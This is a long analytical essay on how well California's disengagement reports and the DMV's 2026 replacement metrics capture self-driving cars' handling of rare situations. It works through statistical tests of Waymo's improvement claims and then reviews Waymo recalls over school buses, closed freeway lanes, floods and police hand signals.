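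Waymo repeated its objection in February 2021, when it had just reported its best figure ever and was still in first place, so it was probably not just reacting to Cruise catching up. In 2018 Waymo's cars had gone more than twice as far between disengagements as Cruise's, which managed 5,205 miles according to The Robot Report. In 2019 Cruise reached 12,221 miles, and Waymo's lead shrank to 8%. In February 2021 Waymo also gave a better reason for its objection. Its testing covered different vehicles, software, environments and objectives, it wrote, so a year's rate "simply can't be predictive of real world performance". The same reasoning applies to comparing Waymo's own rates from one year to the next, as its 2019 post did. For example, Waymo's miles between disengagements dropped in 2021, when it changed both its car and its main test city.

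In January 2020, Kyle Vogt, by then Cruise's chief technology officer, published an essay calling it a "myth" that disengagements gave a meaningful signal of whether a car was ready for commercial use. His main reason, as quoted by GM Authority, was that even a well-trained and attentive safety driver can hardly avoid touching the wheel on sufficiently complex streets. Some of those takeovers happen because other people drive badly. Vogt wanted companies to compare their cars with human drivers in the same environment, using enough data for a statistically significant result, and promised that Cruise would do so once its cars were ready.

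Vogt raised his objections even though Cruise's own figure had improved by 134% in 2019. Cruise also continued to publicize its record. In February 2021 it announced that it had gone the last three months of 2020 without a reportable disengagement, and called this "a 10x improvement" over the same period a year before. This wasn't strictly inconsistent, because Vogt had objected to comparing companies and judging their readiness, and Cruise was describing its own trend. But it was the same kind of comparison Waymo had made in 2019.

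Chris Urmson, who ran Aurora and had once led Google's self-driving team, told Claims Journal that safety drivers feel pressure when they have to decide what to do if they know the company or the public is watching the rate. Starsky had already seen this happen in its truck. Urmson thought the quality of the miles mattered more than the rate, and Aurora was moving its testing into simulation, where it ran more than 750,000 tests a day. Aurora also had little to lose if people stopped looking at the rate, since its cars had averaged 95 miles per disengagement in 2019.

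Jim McPherson, a lawyer specializing in self-driving vehicles, told Claims Journal that some of the companies' objections were valid but others came across as "disingenuous". The companies complained that the numbers lacked context, but they wrote the descriptions themselves, and he thought they explained the circumstances poorly. Pete Kelly, an automotive analyst, wanted the state to define more clearly when a safety driver should take over and to require fuller accounts of what the car did.

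To improve the reports, Templeton later suggested that companies sort disengagements by what the car had done and what a simulation predicted, such as a collision or a broken traffic law without a collision. Separate classes would cover cars so cautious that they blocked traffic and cars that didn't attempt a manoeuvre because they couldn't perform it. The scheme would have covered the Cruise car behind the taco truck. Templeton doubted that companies would apply the classes in the same way without audits.

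### The state's reason for dropping the reports

The California DMV replaced the disengagement reports under new rules, which it adopted on 28 April 2026 after a year of public consultation. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department wrote that it had removed disengagement reporting because it "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The industry had collectively opposed any expansion of the reports, arguing that other measures were more closely connected with safety, and the department agreed.

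The old rule, as printed in the California Code of Regulations, covered only failures and takeovers needed for safety, so a takeover at the end of a shift did not qualify. Waymo noted in its 2016 filing that the DMV had worded the rule that way to exclude routine disengagements. In 2026, however, the DMV criticized the rule for covering "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions".

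Precautionary takeovers are less clear-cut. A safety driver who takes over for a pedestrian waiting at the kerb may believe it is necessary for safety. A company that goes by the driver's belief reports the takeover, while one that goes by a replay of what would have happened without it doesn't. The DMV's description may therefore match what some companies reported, even though it misstates the rule's requirement.

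A narrower rule would solve the problem if the old reports failed because companies had to report routine takeovers. But if they failed because each company decided for itself what to include, the new rule needs to define more clearly what must be reported.

### What companies report now

The DMV replaced the single count with several. Some provisions of the new rules applied immediately and the department is phasing in others, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Two new duties, to report system failures and immobilizations, began 120 days after the rules took effect, which works out to 26 August 2026. Companies file these reports monthly, so the first were due in mid-September.

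System failure reports are the closest successor to disengagement reports. Under the California DMV's final text, a company testing with safety drivers must report every time one of them takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably, including malfunctions that only degrade its driving. The company must give the time, the location to within about ten metres, and a cause, such as software, weather, construction or the actions of other road users. It must report the failure whatever its simulations predict, so it cannot filter its reports by replaying takeovers in simulation, as Waymo did.

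The word "malfunction" may leave out other events, though, likely including edge cases, because a car can misjudge a situation while every part of it works as designed. For example, its cameras might pick up a skateboarder lying flat on his board, but its software might classify him as debris because the engineers never prepared it for that situation. Safety engineers use "functional safety" for problems caused by faults and "safety of the intended function" for designs that fall short without any fault. California's own definition of a safety case lists the two separately.

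Under the old rule, a takeover to save the skateboarder counted because safety required it, but under the new rule it counts only if the misjudgement was a malfunction. The DMV may intend "malfunction" to be read broadly, since its list of causes includes the actions of other road users. But a company could defend a narrow reading, and its reports would then omit many of the failures that matter most for rare situations.

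Companies must report immobilizations only for driverless cars. Broadly, an immobilization occurs when a car is stuck and a human has to intervene, for example by getting in and driving it away, or by driving it remotely if it has no manual controls. Companies must report the time, the place, the vehicle and the road's speed limit. Of the new measures, this one is probably the most informative about unusual situations. If an empty car got stuck behind a taco truck and an employee had to fetch it, the incident could now appear in the state's data.

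A low immobilization rate still would not necessarily show that cars handle rare situations well. A car that drives past a barrier into a flooded street makes a worse mistake than one that stops at the barrier, but it isn't counted unless it gets stuck. The count may also include mechanical breakdowns that involve nothing unusual on the road.

Hard braking is the most objective of the new measures. In the list that the DMV published in February 2026, while the rules were still proposals, a braking event had to meet all of these conditions:

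- the car slows by at least 3 metres per second, or about 7 miles per hour;
- it decelerates at more than 5 metres per second squared, roughly half the acceleration of gravity, for at least half a second;
- the speed limit is 35 miles per hour or higher.

Sensors can measure all of this, so the count doesn't depend on a safety driver's nervousness or an engineer's judgement. But a correct hard stop for a child and a mistaken one for a plastic bag each add one event. The DMV proposed that companies explain the cause of each event when they apply to change a driverless testing permit, but dropped the proposal because it would have taken too much manual work. The speed threshold also excludes streets with a 25-mile-per-hour limit, where pedestrians are common. A car that fails to detect the man climbing out of the canvas bag doesn't brake for him, so the failure adds no event.

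The old reports gave monthly mileage for test cars only, while the February list also covered deployed cars. With that mileage and a count of how often driverless cars get stuck, an outsider could calculate the rate per million miles of real service, which the old reports never allowed. Mileage still doesn't show how often the cars encountered particular situations, such as stopped school buses or flooded streets.

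The state will also receive the companies' federal crash reports, and since 1 July 2026 police have been able to issue notices when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law, according to the law firm Covington. These notices could show that the cars handle some rare situations poorly, but only situations that traffic law covers and only when an officer is there to see the problem.

The permit requirements address edge cases more directly. Applicants must describe a safety case, and the description may explain how their testing covers "unknown unsafe scenarios", meaning dangerous situations that nobody has identified yet. These descriptions go to the DMV and any outside experts it consults, who must keep confidential business information secret, so the public may learn little from them.

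### When the help comes from outside the car

A safety driver watches continuously and can step in without waiting for the car to signal a problem. When there is no safety driver, the system must itself detect when it is in difficulty, and remote assistance staff then help it continue.

Suppose a driverless car reaches a lane closed by cones, where a worker is waving traffic through on the wrong side of the road. The car stops and sends a request to a remote assistant, who looks at the camera feed and either confirms that the car may cross the centre line or gives it a different route. The assistant only gives guidance. The software still steers and brakes, so the car, in the DMV's words, "retains continuous control of the driving function".

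The old reports did not count this kind of help because the system stays on throughout. A car could request advice fifty times in a day, and its owner would correctly report zero disengagements. Cruise reported none in its first 6,400 driverless miles in 2021. Templeton considered this a good result but noted that only a stop order from the remote centre or a software failure notice could have produced a disengagement.

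Driverless testing grew quickly after that. Companies drove 3.27 million driverless test miles in the 2023 reporting year, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders Report a Record 9 Million Test Miles* (2024). Juliussen observed in *California DMV Disengagement Report 2023* (2024) that companies reported few disengagements for these cars. The low count does not mean the cars rarely needed help.

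The new rules address remote assistance mainly through the safety case, in which a company must describe what triggers a request, how quickly staff respond, the average and longest delays in the connection, and how it trains its staff. The DMV had planned to issue a permit to each remote assistant, but dropped the idea after companies objected that these staff do not drive. None of the reports on the DMV's February list includes a count of requests for assistance.

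Such a count would be useful, but it could fall while dangerous mistakes increased. Suppose a car meets 100 odd situations, handles 90 correctly, requests help in eight and makes dangerous mistakes in two. After a software update, it handles 92 correctly, requests help in three and makes dangerous mistakes in five. A safety driver might have caught those five mistakes, and the old reports could have included them. In an empty car, a mistake that harms nobody may not appear in any of the new counts.

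## How much can a year of takeovers say about once-in-a-lifetime situations?

Even if California's counts had none of these problems and each year's disengagements were a fair sample of a system's failures, the sample could still be too small. Waymo's claim was about once-in-a-lifetime situations, and a test fleet does only a limited number of lifetimes' worth of driving in a year.

### A driving lifetime in miles

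A driving lifetime in the United States is roughly 800,000 miles. Licensed drivers averaged 13,735 miles in 2024, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Our Nation's Highways 2026*, and someone who drove that much every year from age 17 to 75 would cover about 797,000 miles. People drive less when they are young and when they are old, but the averages for each age group in MoneyGeek's *What Is the Average Car Mileage Per Year?* add up to almost the same total for someone who drives from 16 until 80.

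Lifetime mileage varies a lot between individuals. Men average 16,550 miles a year and women 10,142, which over 58 years makes about 960,000 and 590,000 miles. Schwall and colleagues equated 6.1 million miles with more than 500 years of driving, which implies a lower average for all drivers of at most 12,200 miles a year. The conclusions below would hold even if the true figure were half as large.

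Waymo rounded its 2018 test mileage in California to 1.2 million, or one and a half lifetimes of 800,000 miles each. Its cars would therefore have met any given once-in-a-lifetime situation 1.5 times that year on average. If such encounters come at random, the chance of having none in $m$ miles is $e^{-m/800{,}000}$, which is 22% for 1.2 million miles. With the exact mileage in The Robot Report, 1,271,587, the average rises to 1.6 encounters and the chance of none falls to 20%.

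Waymo could show that its cars got better at handling a situation only if they met it in both 2017 and 2018. The 352,545 miles that Waymo (2018) reported for 2017 are less than half a lifetime of driving. The cars had only about a 28% chance of meeting a given once-in-a-lifetime situation at least once in each year. If only one driver in ten ever meets a situation, there is an 85% chance that it never came up in Waymo's 2018 California driving.

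By the end of 2018, Waymo's cars had driven more than 10 million miles across the country, or over twelve lifetimes of driving. They had probably encountered most once-in-a-lifetime situations, and Waymo's engineers could learn from those encounters. But the disengagement rate that Waymo cited covered only California.

### Two explanations for one headline

The overall fall in Waymo's disengagement rate is unlikely to be due to chance. At the 2017 rate, its cars would have had about 227 disengagements in 2018, twice the 114 that Techwire reported. If disengagements are independent, a fall this large would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 tries, and the true fall was probably between 32% and 63%. They may not be independent, since one confusing junction can cause several before engineers deal with it. But even if they came in threes, a fall like this would happen by chance only about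 once in 100 tries.

The previous year's evidence of improvement was much weaker. In its 2018 post, Waymo wrote that its report showed "a continued improvement year-over-year", because the rate had fallen from 0.20 to 0.18 disengagements per thousand miles. Over 352,545 miles, that is a difference of about seven disengagements, which could easily be due to chance.

So the statement that Waymo's cars needed fewer disengagements per mile in 2018 is statistically solid. The statement about rare situations is not. Waymo's filings don't show how many disengagements came from rare situations, so suppose that about one in ten did in 2017, or six of the 63. Two quite different things could then have happened in 2018:

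| | 2017 | 2018, if nothing improved in rare situations | 2018, if the rare-situation rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagements in rare situations | 6 | 22 | 11 |
| All other disengagements | 57 | 92 | 103 |
| Total | 63 | 114 | 114 |

The middle column has more rare disengagements than 2017 only because the cars drove 3.6 times as far. Waymo would have reported the same total, rate and 50% improvement in both cases.

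An engineer at Waymo could have sorted the disengagements and counted the rare ones, but the counts might not have shown whether rare disengagements had become less frequent. If she found six in 2017 and 22 in 2018, the usual 95% range would run from a fall of almost 60% in the underlying rate per mile to a rise to two and a half times its old level. If she found 11 in 2018, the range would run from a fall of about 80% to a rise of more than a third. Both ranges include a halving of the rate and no change. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 2017 count of six, because another year of identical driving might well have produced three or ten.

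More driving would help, but an 80% chance of detecting a halving in the rate of rare disengagements would require about 49 of them in the first year. At the rate in this example, that takes 2.9 million miles in each year, eight times what Waymo drove in California in 2017. Even then, the result would only show whether the cars had improved across all rare situations together, not whether they had improved at handling any particular one, such as a man jumping out of a canvas bag.

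### How many encounters without a failure are enough?

A better test of one situation would count how often the car met it, as well as how often it failed. If a car mishandles a situation with probability $p$, and the encounters are independent, the chance that it handles $n$ of them in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for $p$ gives

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

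Under what statisticians call the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in 300 encounters can claim with 95% confidence that the car fails less than 1% of the time. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that if the true failure rate were higher than the claimed limit, a run with no failures would happen at most 5% of the time. This does not mean the claim has a 95% chance of being true, because that probability also depends on what the tester knew about the car beforehand.

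A car that meets a situation once every 800,000 miles needs to drive 240 million miles to meet it 300 times. At Waymo's 2018 pace in California, that would have taken about 190 years. The approximation is inaccurate for very small numbers, but the exact formula works. If Waymo's cars met the man in the canvas bag twice in 2018 and handled him correctly both times, we could claim with 95% confidence only that they fail less than 78% of the time.

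The same arithmetic produced one of the best-known figures in the debate over self-driving cars. In *Driving to safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, asked how far such cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. According to Zhao and colleagues, Kalra and Paddock used the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads. Dividing three by that rate gives 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death.

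Showing that the cars are somewhat safer than human drivers takes much longer. RAND estimates that it would take about 5 billion miles to show a death rate 20% below the human one. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the cars about 43, a difference only just large enough to rule out luck.

These figures are about deaths, and many deaths happen in situations that every driver knows. But they explain why people turned to disengagements. A fleet has far more disengagements than deaths, so it can collect a usable number without driving for decades. However, this large sample consists mostly of the events that are easiest to collect.

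#### What a tester knows before the road test

A company usually has evidence besides road miles, because it checks its design, runs simulations and stages tests before its cars drive far on public roads. Zhao and colleagues developed a method called conservative Bayesian inference that counts this earlier evidence without giving it too much weight.

In ordinary Bayesian statistics, an assessor has to assign a probability to every possible failure rate before looking at the test results. Few people can do this honestly for something as rare as a fatal crash, and their guesses can determine the answer. Zhao and colleagues instead ask for one statement that the assessor can defend, such as being 90% sure that the car meets its engineering goal. Many sets of probabilities fit that statement, and the assessor uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion.

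If $\theta$ is the assessor's prior confidence that the failure rate is no higher than the goal $\varepsilon$, and the aim is to show that the rate is below a limit $p$, then after $n$ miles without a failure

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

In the worst case, all the remaining doubt is concentrated just above the limit, because a car that is barely too dangerous is more likely to pass the test by luck than a more dangerous one.

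If an assessor starts out 90% sure that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers, the method needs 69 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are at least as safe as human drivers. If the assessor is only 10% sure, it needs 476 million, far more than RAND's 275 million. The method can also require many more miles once people have died. With 43 deaths and the 90% starting point, it needs 79 billion miles instead of 5 billion.

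The formula also works for encounters. Suppose that staged tests have made an assessor 90% sure that a car mishandles a particular rare situation less than once in 10,000 encounters. She then needs about 76 successful encounters on the road, instead of 300, to be 95% sure that it fails less than 1% of the time. Those 76 encounters would still take some 60 million miles. If the staged tests had already made her 95% sure, she would need no road miles. Nearly all of her confidence therefore comes from the evidence she had before the road test.

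### The curse of rarity

Rare situations are also hard for cars to learn from. Liu and Feng called this the "curse of rarity" and argued that it is the root of the long-tail problem.

Engineers train a neural network by showing it batches of examples and, after each batch, adjusting it in the direction that would have improved its performance. Most driving examples contain no danger, so they add random noise to these adjustments without showing which ones would help in an emergency. This noise can obscure what the network could learn from the few dangerous examples.

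Liu and Feng compared two ways of estimating the right adjustment, one from all the driving data and one from the safety-critical events alone. Both are correct on average. But if critical events make up a share $\rho$ of the data, the variance of the first estimate is at least $1/\rho$ times that of the second. With one critical event per million examples, it is at least a million times as large. The proof assumes that critical and ordinary examples typically make contributions of the same size, which Liu and Feng consider most realistic early in training.

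This weakens one argument in Waymo's favour, that software which has improved in ordinary traffic has probably improved in rare situations too. Software trained on whatever a fleet encounters will improve fastest in the situations with the most examples. The fleet's disengagement rate could then fall for years because of progress with common situations such as parked vans and merging traffic.

But companies can learn in other ways. Liu and Feng first suggest training only on critical events, including near misses that the car handled well, because a system can learn only what to avoid from crashes. Waymo was already doing something similar when it turned one real left turn into thousands of simulated ones, so its cars may well have improved in rare situations in 2018. If they did, the improvement probably came from deliberate work on those situations, and the disengagement rate is a poor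 measure of how well that work went.

### The best case for Waymo's claim

One argument for Waymo's claim avoids the problem of small samples by grouping all rare situations together instead of taking them one at a time.

Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of rare situation and a car meets each of them once every 800,000 miles. It then meets a rare situation every 80 miles. On these assumptions, Waymo's cars had about 4,400 such encounters in California in 2017 and 15,900 in 2018. Even if every reported disengagement happened in a rare situation, the cars got through 98.6% of those encounters without a disengagement in 2017, and 99.3% in 2018. A car that goes 11,017 miles between disengagements would get through about 138 rare situations in that distance.

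This is a better argument than the one in Waymo's post. Nobody has to sort the disengagements by rarity, and there are thousands of encounters. But it depends heavily on how many kinds of rare situation there are:

| Kinds of rare situation | A car meets one every | Encounters in 2018 | Largest share that could have ended in a reported disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8,000 miles | 159 | 72% |
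| 1,000 | 800 miles | 1,590 | 7.2% |
| 10,000 | 80 miles | 15,900 | 0.7% |

With 10,000 kinds, Waymo's record looks excellent. With 100, it is compatible with cars that fail in most rare situations.

Nobody knows the right number, partly because it depends on how finely one divides situations up. A skateboarder lying on his board at night could count as a different kind from one lying there in daylight. An easier question is how often drivers meet anything that strange. If it happened once every 80 miles, the average American driver would have a once-in-a-lifetime experience about 170 times a year, or nearly every other day. That is possible only if most are so mild that people forget them by the evening, such as seeing a sofa strapped to the roof of a small car.

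Some rare situations, such as following a sofa, don't require much skill from the car. A large sample of rare situations probably consists mostly of easy ones, so a high success rate shows little about the hard ones. Counting only the hard ones would probably leave too few encounters for the rate to show much.

The argument also assumes that the cars meet rare situations as often as other drivers do, which isn't true of cars that stay parked during dust storms. It assumes that safety drivers catch the system's mistakes and that companies report them. And it concerns an average, which can look good even if the car handles some situations very badly. A car that always failed in 50 of the 10,000 kinds of rare situation, and never in the rest, would have had about 79 disengagements in rare situations in 2018. That is well within Waymo's 114, even if the 50 included the most dangerous situations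 on the list.

Even if all these conditions held, the argument would better support the claim that Waymo's cars already handled most rare situations than Waymo's claim that they were getting better at them. The argument sets an upper limit on how often the cars failed in rare situations. That limit fell from 1.4% to 0.7%, but the actual failure rate may not have fallen. In the earlier example without any improvement, six rare disengagements in 4,400 encounters and 22 in 15,900 both come to about 0.14%.

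### Causes that appear only once

A list of disengagements contains more information about the long tail than their total does, provided that someone has recorded the causes properly. The statistician I. J. Good published a way to extract it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, his wartime colleague in codebreaking. According to the Good–Turing estimate,

$$\text{chance that the next disengagement has a new cause} \approx \frac{\text{number of causes seen exactly once}}{\text{total number of disengagements}}$$

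To see why this works, we can take one disengagement off the list at random and pretend it hasn't happened yet. It would be a surprise only if its cause appears nowhere else on the list. The share of disengagements with one-off causes is therefore a good guide to how often the next one will have a new cause. Ecologists use the same reasoning to judge how many species a survey has missed.

In an invented example, two fleets each drive a million miles and have 100 disengagements, so their rates are identical. In the first fleet, 90 disengagements come from a dozen recurring causes, such as misjudged merges, and ten have causes that appear only once. In the second, 40 come from recurring causes and 60 have causes that appear only once. The chance that the next disengagement has a new cause is about 10% in the first fleet and 60% in the second, give or take roughly ten percentage points.

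If the engineers fixed every recurring cause, the rate would drop by about 90% for the first fleet but by only 40% for the second, whose engineers would then keep facing problems that nobody had seen before.

Comparing the estimate from one year to the next would directly test Waymo's inference. Suppose the overall rate fell from 18 disengagements per 100,000 miles to 9, while the share with one-off causes rose from a sixth to a third. New causes would then have appeared at 3 per 100,000 miles in both years, and the whole improvement would have come from problems the engineers already knew about. The comparison has to use the same number of miles for each year, because causes that look like one-offs in a short drive often recur in a longer one.

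Outsiders couldn't do this with California's reports, because companies kept reusing a few descriptions. At most 3.7% of the disengagements for 2022 and 2023 could have had a description that appeared just once. The low share reflects how companies filled in the forms more than how varied the failures were, since a label as broad as "perception discrepancy" makes a one-off failure look like a recurring one.

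A company with detailed logs could produce a usable estimate, but the estimate would cover only failures that led to a disengagement on streets where its cars had driven. The share of surprises would probably rise sharply in a new city.

### Why a falling trend can't simply continue

One year's fall in disengagement rates proves little about rare situations. Several years of falling rates might seem more convincing, and people may be tempted to extrapolate from them to predict when the cars will be good enough.

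*Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data from Autonomous Vehicles* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021) models disengagements as random events whose rate per 1,000 miles changes gradually over time. It uses the dates of individual disengagements from December 2017 to November 2019, including 224 from Waymo's cars over 2.71 million miles. Over those two years, the rate fell at three self-driving car developers, Waymo, Cruise and Pony AI, but stayed flat at a fourth, Zoox.

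Of the three standard curves that they tried, one called a Gompertz curve fitted Waymo's record best. Hong and colleagues did not extend it beyond 2019, but their published estimates make it possible to do so and to compare the result with what Waymo later reported:

| Reporting year | Miles per disengagement on the fitted curve | Miles per disengagement Waymo reported |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 (within the fitted data) | 13,400 | 13,219 |
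| 2020 | 25,000 | 29,945 |
| 2021 | 57,000 | about 8,000 |
| 2022 | 135,000 | 17,060 |
| 2025 | 2 million | 19,234 |

The later figures on the curve are rough because small changes in the estimates have large effects after several years. Even so, the forecast was good for one year, off by a factor of seven the next, and by a factor of about 100 by 2025.

A forecaster in 2019 could not have known from the disengagement data that Waymo would change its car, its main test city and later its use of safety drivers. This is one reason not to rely on forecasts based on that data.

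The other reason is that the curve assumes a limited total number of disengagements. Software engineers use similar curves to predict how many bugs are left in a program, assuming that testers gradually find a limited number of them. With the estimates for Waymo, a car that drove 1,000 miles every day forever would have only about 86 disengagements in total. That may describe recurring faults on familiar streets fairly well, but the long tail consists of new situations that may never run out.

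Zhao and colleagues think such forecasts are useful for planning. Some of them had fitted similar models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements and found that correcting for past errors could make the forecasts more accurate. But Zhao and colleagues warn against using such forecasts to decide whether a car is safe, however accurate the forecasts have been so far.

Their main objection is that a falling trend over many software updates doesn't mean each update was an improvement, and some updates make a system worse. Safety depends on the version on the road now. If the latest update introduced a serious fault, the trend will look just as good as before until the fault causes a failure, which could take a very long time if the fault appears only in a rare situation.

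A trend would be a sounder basis for safety claims if a company could show that every update made its cars less likely to fail dangerously. Zhao and colleagues write that no one has yet invented such an argument and that it may not be feasible. Their method can still quantify how much of an old version's record carries over to a new one.

Driving 69 million miles without a death was enough for the car to satisfy an assessor who was 90% sure of it at the start. Suppose its developer now releases an update. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse than the old one, it needs no further testing. If she is 99% sure, it needs about 19 million miles without a death. If she is 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, more than twice as many as the original.

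## How have driverless cars handled unusual situations?

In September 2025 a software update made Waymo's driverless cars worse at waiting for school buses. Zhao and colleagues had warned that a falling trend can hide this kind of setback. The school bus problem could not have appeared in a disengagement rate, because the cars had no safety drivers to take over.

Outsiders learn about such failures mainly from crash investigations and recalls. In the US, a company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Recalling a driverless car usually means updating its software or restricting where it drives, so the cars often stay in service. The company's filing normally describes the defect and the remedy and lists the dates of the main events. These filings contain far more information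 than California's disengagement reports did, although in both cases companies describe their own failures.

### Stopped school buses

When an American school bus stops with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, other drivers generally have to stop and stay stopped. Waymo's cars stopped or slowed down, but some then drove on while the stop arm was still out.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained why its cars sometimes drove past school buses after a software update. The software has features that keep the car from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. The update changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking it, and the car drove past to clear the way. The same features had not caused this before the update.

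Most of the fleet received the update in mid-September. On 22 September, in the earliest case Waymo traced to the fault, a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then passed it. NHTSA opened an investigation in October after a media report that a Waymo car had failed to stay stopped for a bus, according to Michigan Public (2025). Waymo's engineers found the cause that month, and between 5 and 17 November the company sent a correction to all 3,067 cars. Waymo reported 12 citations and no collisions.

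Schools documented more illegal passings, with 19 in Austin, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas*, and six in Atlanta. In one of the Austin cases, a car passed the bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road, according to a school district letter quoted by Government Technology. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the district wanted Waymo to stay away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times until the company could ensure that its cars would obey the law.

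The gap between 12 citations and 25 passings may only mean that police didn't cite every passing. But some of the passings may have had another cause, which the November correction might not have fixed.

Waymo's robotaxis continued to pass stopped school buses. The National Transportation Safety Board says it is investigating a 12 January 2026 incident in Austin and similar ones there. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the correction had worked, because "a majority of incidents occurred after" it, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026.

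The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it, because the period after it was much longer. The fix was complete eight weeks after the first known case, and the year that followed had about 36 weeks of school. Even if the fix had cut weekly passings by three-quarters, more than half of all the incidents would still have come after it.

Waymo's statement about citations makes such a large immediate improvement less likely, though. If cars stopped passing buses in March, nearly all the passings after the November 2025 correction happened within about 13 school weeks. To outnumber those from the eight weeks before the correction, they must have continued at more than 60% of the earlier weekly rate. Alternatively, cars may have kept passing buses after March without being cited. Waymo's fleet was growing, so the improvement per mile may have been larger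 than the weekly improvement, but the correction clearly didn't end the problem.

Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, and Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often they do before deciding on the recall. The filing doesn't include those figures, so readers can't tell whether Waymo's cars did this more or less often than human drivers, even during the weeks with the fault.

### Closed freeway lanes

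Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways without a safety driver in November 2025. By May 2026, its cars had driven into closed roadworks 13 times.

According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix and into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones closing off a lane and entered active roadworks. Waymo found that the software had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognize the construction zone, or both. In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, a passenger said his car sped up despite construction signs, lights and police in the distance.

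Waymo took its cars off freeways on 19 May and began updating them on 16 June. The new software was better at recognizing construction zones, ranked them above other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also improved its advance information about planned closures and made it easier for remote assistance staff to help a car that had entered one. Freeway rides resumed on 25 June.

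The repair addressed every cause that Waymo had identified, but closed-lane incidents continued. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported eight more between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. The last three happened even though Waymo had tightened its operating limits on 6 November to keep cars away from closed lanes, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an account of the filings in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong.

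On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended driverless freeway trips in the rest of the country, and on 19 November it filed a recall covering all 4,488 of its cars. It was still working on the remedy at the end of November. Waymo told CBS News that it would continue testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, so it will again use takeovers on freeways to help find problems.

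It is hard to say how much the June repair achieved, because the public doesn't know how many closed lanes Waymo's cars met before and after it, though Waymo may know. Incidents were almost as frequent in autumn (11 within 40 days) as in spring (13 within 38 days). But Waymo had more cars by autumn and had expanded its service area in August, so its cars may have met many more closed lanes. If they met 50 in the spring period and 500 in the autumn one, the share they mishandled would have fallen from 26% to about 2%. If they met 100 in each period, it would have fallen only from 13% to 11%.

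The DMV had good reason to act in either case, because people work on foot behind those cones. Nobody had been hurt in 24 incidents, but that is little reassurance when the repair has already failed once.

#### The rolling roadblock

The DMV also justified the ban by citing an incident earlier in November, when a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles during a "traffic break". In a traffic break, police cars with their lights on weave slowly across all the lanes to prevent overtaking, usually to clear the road ahead for removing debris or dealing with a crash. The Waymo drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it, according to Rivers.

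A traffic break is closer to an edge case than a row of cones is. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Mack Hogan recalled that he had never heard of a traffic break before he moved to California, and that his first one confused him. He slowed down and stayed behind the police car anyway, because an officer swerving with lights flashing probably didn't want anyone to speed past.

Hogan had no experience of traffic breaks, but he knew enough about police and traffic to guess what this one was for. Waymo's claim about edge cases depends on its cars having the same ability, at least for situations they have never encountered. A single incident can't show how often the cars lack it, but in this case a car with an excellent record in ordinary traffic did worse than Hogan.

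### Floods and hand signals

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit. The Miami Herald's *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* reports that this happened in San Antonio during a storm. The system detected the water and classified it as possibly too deep to cross, but the car slowed and kept going.

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo responded the same day with weather restrictions and map changes that kept its cars away from faster roads when flooding was a risk. It recalled 3,791 cars, all of which already had these restrictions, and began work on a permanent remedy. NHTSA replied that Waymo had not supplied the permanent remedy and required an amended report.

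The restrictions make passengers safer by reducing exposure to flooded roads, $e_i$ in the formula for the disengagement rate. They don't change $m_i$, the chance that the system mishandles a flooded road. They also depend on predicting where roads will flood. In May, after the restrictions were in place, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, CBS News reported. Some of these may have been slower streets, which the April restrictions were not meant to cover.

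On 8 May 2026, a police officer directing traffic by hand at a junction signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then hid the officer from the car's sensors. When the junction looked clear, the car drove on and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* and Tiền Phong. Waymo found that its software did not reliably keep following an officer's instruction once the officer was out of view. Waymo has linked no other collision to this fault.

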